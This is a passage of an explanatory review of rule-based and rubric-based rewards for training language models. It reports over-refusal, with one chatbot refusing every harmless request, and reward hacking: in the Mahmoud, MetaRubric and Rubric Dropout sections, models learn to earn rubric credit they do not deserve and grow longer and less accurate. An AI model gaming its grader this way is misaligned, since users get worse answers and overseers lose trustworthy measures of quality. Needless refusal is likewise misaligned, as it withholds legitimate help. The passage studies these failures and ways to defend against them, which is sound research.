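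The principles are broad. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, object that a guideline such as "choose the response that is less harmful" lets the model decide what counts as harm. Their team at OpenAI wanted a chatbot to follow a much more detailed policy on requests about crime, hate speech, erotic content and self-harm. Their method has four steps:

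1. Researchers write propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer. One is that the answer contains a short apology, and another is that it criticizes the user's request.
2. They write rules that rank combinations of propositions. When the chatbot should refuse, the best answer apologizes briefly and declines. A refusal that scolds the user ranks lower, and an answer with forbidden content ranks last.
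3. A grading model reads each answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true.
4. The software multiplies the probabilities by weights, adds them up and adds the result to a helpfulness score from an ordinary reward model.

The total reward is therefore

helpfulness score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … ,

where each p is a probability from the grading model and each w is its weight. The sum also includes the probability that the answer belongs in each rank. The table shows a simplified version with invented numbers for a user who asks for malware.

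| Answer | Helpfulness score | Refuses (weight 2) | Scolds (weight −1) | Forbidden content (weight −3) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 2.35 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.30 |
| Working malware | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.80 |

Going by helpfulness alone, the malware would win. The rules put the three answers in the right order.

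Software can choose the weights instead of a person. For each request, a language model writes four answers of known quality, such as one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with forbidden content. The software then looks for weights that score each better answer at least one point above each worse one. The search takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 requests per category are enough.

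The small questions make the grading more reliable. Mu and colleagues observed that language models are better at deciding whether a text contains an apology than at rating the text against a long policy. Even so, accuracy depended heavily on the size of the grading model. The largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, judged 93.6% of the propositions correctly. Three smaller ones got 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8% right, the last worse than flipping a coin. With smaller graders, the chatbot stayed about as safe but refused more harmless requests.

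### How much human labeling did the rules replace?

The researchers labeled 518 answers by hand to adjust the instructions for the grading model. For comparison, they trained another chatbot on ratings from annotators who had worked with similar policies for months. The annotators collected four answers to each safety-related request, rated them from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal answer. If they did this for all 5,871 training requests, they produced about 23,500 ratings, 45 times the number of answers the researchers labeled. Those ratings were only about 1% of the reward model's data, because most of it concerned helpfulness.

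The ratio of 45 to one exaggerates the saving, since the researchers had to judge many propositions for each answer. The method uses roughly 13 to 18 propositions per answer, depending on the kind of answer, or about 7,600 yes-or-no judgments in total. At 10 seconds each, these would take 21 hours. If an annotator needs a minute per rating, which is a guess, 23,500 ratings would take about 390 hours. The 21 hours don't include writing the propositions or revising the grader's instructions.

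Human evaluators who didn't know which model had written which answer then compared three chatbots. F1 here combines the two percentages in the table.

| Training data | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests that the chatbot answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

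The chatbot trained with rules scored clearly higher on F1 than the one trained with human ratings, but its 1.3-point lead over the one trained only for helpfulness is within the margin of error. Most of the test requests were harmless, which raises the score of a chatbot that seldom refuses. On 790 unsafe requests from real conversations, an automated check found no forbidden content in 69% of the answers from the helpfulness-only chatbot, 96% from the one with rules and nearly 100% from the one with human ratings. A developer who puts safety first might still prefer the human ratings, although the chatbot trained with them refused about one harmless request in seven.

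The annotators' problems came largely from their instructions. Some of those who ranked answers to messages about self-harm preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help someone in another country. The first chatbot trained on the human ratings refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to the training examples for harmless requests. Only a third of those examples included a low-rated refusal, too few for the reward model to learn that refusing could be wrong. They repaired the data by adding about 50 different refusals as bad examples, and the table shows the chatbot trained on the repaired data.

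Both mistakes are systematic errors in hand labels, and correcting them takes longer than editing an instruction for the grading model.

To match the rules' labeling budget, the researchers also cut the human data for a smaller chatbot to 518 answers. Its F1 fell from 85.7 to 81.5, while with the rules it reached 94.1. Different people did the labeling in the two cases, so the comparison is rough. The task also suits rules unusually well. Mu and colleagues expect more difficulty with subjective work such as judging an essay. For that, they suggest using rules for simple requirements like avoiding slang and human ratings for the overall impression.

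### A rubric for every question

A few rules can cover thousands of refusals, because a good refusal looks much the same whatever the request. But a good answer to a medical question depends on the question, so developers now often give each question its own rubric. A grading model checks each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the sum of all the weights. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and last, its reward is 0.7. Shan and Shao treat constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object, differing in how general they are.

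Expert rubrics take a lot of work. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 medical conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, one for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, or about ten per conversation. If each criterion took two minutes to write, which is a guess, a rubric would take about 20 minutes and the whole set about 1,600 hours.

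The expert time needed to write rubrics grows with the number of questions, as it does with labels. But a language model can use one rubric to grade any number of answers to the same question, and training requires a great many answers. In a medical experiment in Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues' *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model went through 12,519 questions five times and wrote 16 answers to each question every time, for a total of about a million answers. Grading them by hand at five minutes each would take 83,000 hours, while writing a rubric for every question at 20 minutes each would take about 4,200 hours.

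Instead of grading a million answers by hand, developers usually have people rate a few answers to each question and train a reward model to imitate their ratings, as in Mu and colleagues' comparison. By this estimate, four ratings at five minutes each take an expert 20 minutes, about as long as writing a rubric, so the choice depends on which trains a better model.

Rubrics seem to be better than asking a grading model for a single overall score. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 study by Gunjal and colleagues, compared the two as training rewards and found that rubrics improved results on HealthBench by up to about 30% in relative terms. Language models wrote the training rubrics with the help of reference answers, so the study shows the value of the format more than the value of an expert's time.

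### Why errors matter more in training

In a fixed collection of examples, a wrong rule affects a fixed share of them, and the damage to the end model is limited to the error floor. A language model that learns from a rubric also produces the examples that the rubric grades, so if a kind of bad answer scores well, training makes it more common.

Most of these studies use a training method that compares several answers to the same question. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Suppose four answers deserve 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The average is 0.575, so training makes the last answer less likely. If the grader wrongly adds 0.2 to that answer's score, it gets 0.7 and the average rises to 0.625. Training then makes the worst answer more likely and the three better ones less likely.

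*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) shows how easily a grader can make this mistake. In one example, a patient who has had a stent fitted asks how often to go for checkups and whether this varies by region. One rubric item is to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gives credit anyway.

An experiment measured this problem using 1,000 answers that had received credit for a particular criterion. A stronger model deleted everything that met the criterion and left general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the stronger model instead deleted general remarks and kept the required content, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. The required content therefore affected the grades, but much less than it should have.

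Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions, using machine-written rubrics from the RubricHub collection. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap, in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but more expensive, in others. A panel of three stronger models graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

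At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had just started to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Questions | Training grader | Wrong share of new credit, early in training | Wrong share of new credit, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 39% | 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 75% |
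| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 15–21% throughout |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

Late in training with the weaker grader, the model mostly learned to earn credit it didn't deserve. Repeating the medical run with models two and four times as large gave the same pattern.

An ordinary accuracy check could easily have missed this. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the graders with medical experts on about 3,200 judgments of answers from older models. On a score that averages F1 for passing and failing criteria, GPT-4o-mini got 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B got 80.2. The gap is small given how much cheaper GPT-4o-mini is, but the older models hadn't learned to exploit that grader. A team that checks its grader before training therefore needs to check it again on answers from later in the run.

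Training also improved the medical model's score on HealthBench, an outside test, from a starting point of 21.4%. With the weaker grader, the score rose to 29.3% after 200 training steps, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the stronger grader, it reached 31.9% and was still at 31.6% at the end.

The graders' mistakes fell into three groups. In 36% of them, a criterion had several parts and the grader accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. An expert could prevent some of these mistakes by splitting compound criteria into separate ones, much as Mu and colleagues split their policy into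 propositions.

### Can a model satisfy the rubric and still get worse?

A perfect grader would not solve the problem if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model trained with the stronger grader. They had the same three panel models compare its answers to 500 questions with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when using the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without them.

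Without the rubrics, the panel also rated several aspects of each answer from 1 to 7.

| Aspect | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training lengthened the model's answers from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and they contained more claims, including more false ones. The rubrics encouraged this, since 90.2% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other faults. By the end of training, the model met more of the criteria for including something (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of those for avoiding faults (49.6%, down from 51.6%).

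The imbalance resembles one at the Snorkel workshop, where people found it unnatural to write rules for the "no" answer. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways an answer can be misleading or irrelevant.

The result is less clear-cut than the two percentages make it look. The instructions for judging without a rubric told the panel to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. These instructions favored the original model's style, although a patient might well favor it too. The judges were language models, not doctors. And the same training had improved the model considerably by HealthBench's physician-written criteria.

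HealthBench rubrics are somewhat better balanced, with 76.1% of their weight on what an answer should include and 22.5% on faults it should avoid. When the panel compared answers to HealthBench questions, the gap between the two ways of judging was smaller. Leaving out ties, the trained model won on 68% of the questions when judged with the rubrics, and the original won on 57% when judged without them. But this was the same model, trained on machine-written rubrics, so the comparison doesn't show how a model trained on the physicians' rubrics would do.

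### Making rubrics harder to exploit

One remedy, used in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), is to remove a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary then no longer reliably earns credit for good organization. Within a step, the same reduced rubric applies to all 16 answers to a question, so their scores remain comparable. The change requires no extra grading.

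GPT-4o-mini was the grader, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, tracked progress. The table shows Claude's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with about half the criteria removed.

| Test | Reward | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | Half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | Full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
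| ResearchQA | Half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 with the full rubric. The best scores were nearly equal, particularly on the medical test, so dropping criteria would help little if a team knew when to stop training. Most teams don't know when to stop, because the training reward keeps rising after the answers have started to get worse. It is also possible to drop too many criteria. On the medical test, dropping 60% of them gave a slightly lower score late in training than dropping none.

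Repeated criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and the software drops each with probability one half, it drops both only a quarter of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping each group together raises that to half the time. This improved the late scores further at every model size.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without an expensive judge. At intervals during training, they show the model the rubric and have it write answers. They then measure how likely the model would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. As long as this likelihood rises, the model is still learning what the rubric describes. In all four main runs, the likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of when the panel's score peaked. The training grader's score kept rising almost to the end, so with the weaker grader it did not help show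 when to stop.

Fan and Yoon change how the grader gives credit. For each criterion, it scores whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is there and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of these three scores, so an answer that gets 0.9 for satisfying the criterion but 0.1 for containing the content earns at most 0.1. The full method also revises the rubrics and their weights during training and checks whether another model can find key facts in the answer. Together, these changes raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6 to 20 points over training with a fixed rubric. The gain on HealthBench-Hard was about 3 points.

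Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the gaps before training starts. Their system, RubricArmor, works on one rubric at a time:

1. A language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion. If the question is about the capital of France and the rubric only checks for "Paris", the answer could correctly name Paris but place it in Asia.
2. A separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious flaw.
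3. Another model revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses credit, and a reviewer checks that the other criteria still work.
4. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row bring no change.

This is close to the way ripple-down rules grow, with a new condition for each error, except that the system searches for errors instead of waiting for them to appear. The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The revised rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass.

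Writing out a bad answer was important. When the system only described possible flaws, accuracy was 71.7%, perhaps because some of the flaws weren't real and the repairs penalized good answers. The revised rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, averaging 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one set of tests.

Training with the rubrics also gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models. For the smallest model, the length-corrected rate at which a judge preferred its answers to a reference model's rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing rubrics. The length correction suggests that the model wasn't simply writing more, but the study didn't measure exploitation as directly as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

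### Do experts still have to write the rules?

GPT-4o's labeling functions were generally less precise than those of Zhang and colleagues, but GPT-4o is now an old model, and methods for getting rules out of language models have also improved.

*Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes most rules from earlier systems as shallow because they match words and miss the meaning. Its system, EXPONA, combines several kinds of rule. A language model writes keyword rules from a description of the task and the possible labels. Other rules are small classifiers that learn from a few clean labels and abstain when unsure, and still others compare the meaning of texts. The software then discards rules that look unreliable or redundant.

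On 11 text collections, EXPONA's rules covered 98.9% of examples on average, compared with 78.6% to 95.1% for other automatic methods. Models trained on its labels had F1 scores 3% to 46% higher in relative terms. On ChemProt, where hand-written keyword rules had done poorly, its end model scored twice as high as one competitor's. These comparisons are only with other automatic methods, so they don't show that EXPONA writes better rules than a specialist. Somebody also has to provide it with a small set of clean labels.

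Language models can also write safety rules. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 400 rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each pair of answers, their system picks the five rules that are most relevant and separate the answers most clearly. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the resulting labels had the highest safety score on a public leaderboard in January 2025, ahead of much larger models. But GPT-4 worked from examples that included Anthropic's constitution and an existing list of safety categories, so its rules drew partly on work people had already done.

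The RubricArmor experiments provide the clearest sign of progress. Five language models wrote rubrics for the same questions, and one fixed model graded the answers. The table shows how often the grader picked the better answer with these rubrics on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons on which guessing would score 50%.

| Model that wrote the rubrics | Written in one go | After RubricArmor's revisions |
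|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.5% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.7% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 83.5% | 87.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 85.4% | 86.3% |

The choice of model mattered more than the revisions. GLM-5.1's first attempt was better than anything the three weakest models produced after up to seven rounds of revision. This may be partly because a strong model can work out the answer and put it in the rubric, which helps on questions with a right answer.

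That advantage shrinks when the standard depends on policy or specialist judgment that isn't written down. Mu and colleagues assume that the people responsible have already agreed on which requests the chatbot should refuse and how. No model could have worked out that policy from the requests alone, and the researchers needed hand-labeled answers to check whether the grader was applying it correctly.

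An expert could also help with RubricArmor's second step, where the judge is a language model whose mistakes can end up in the rubric. Deciding whether an answer is seriously flawed takes less imagination than listing everything a good answer needs, but it can take more time. Seven rounds at five minutes each take 35 minutes per question, compared with the 20 minutes assumed for writing a rubric from scratch. The expert would save time only if they checked just a sample of the flaws, or if a flaw found in one rubric led to repairs in many similar ones.
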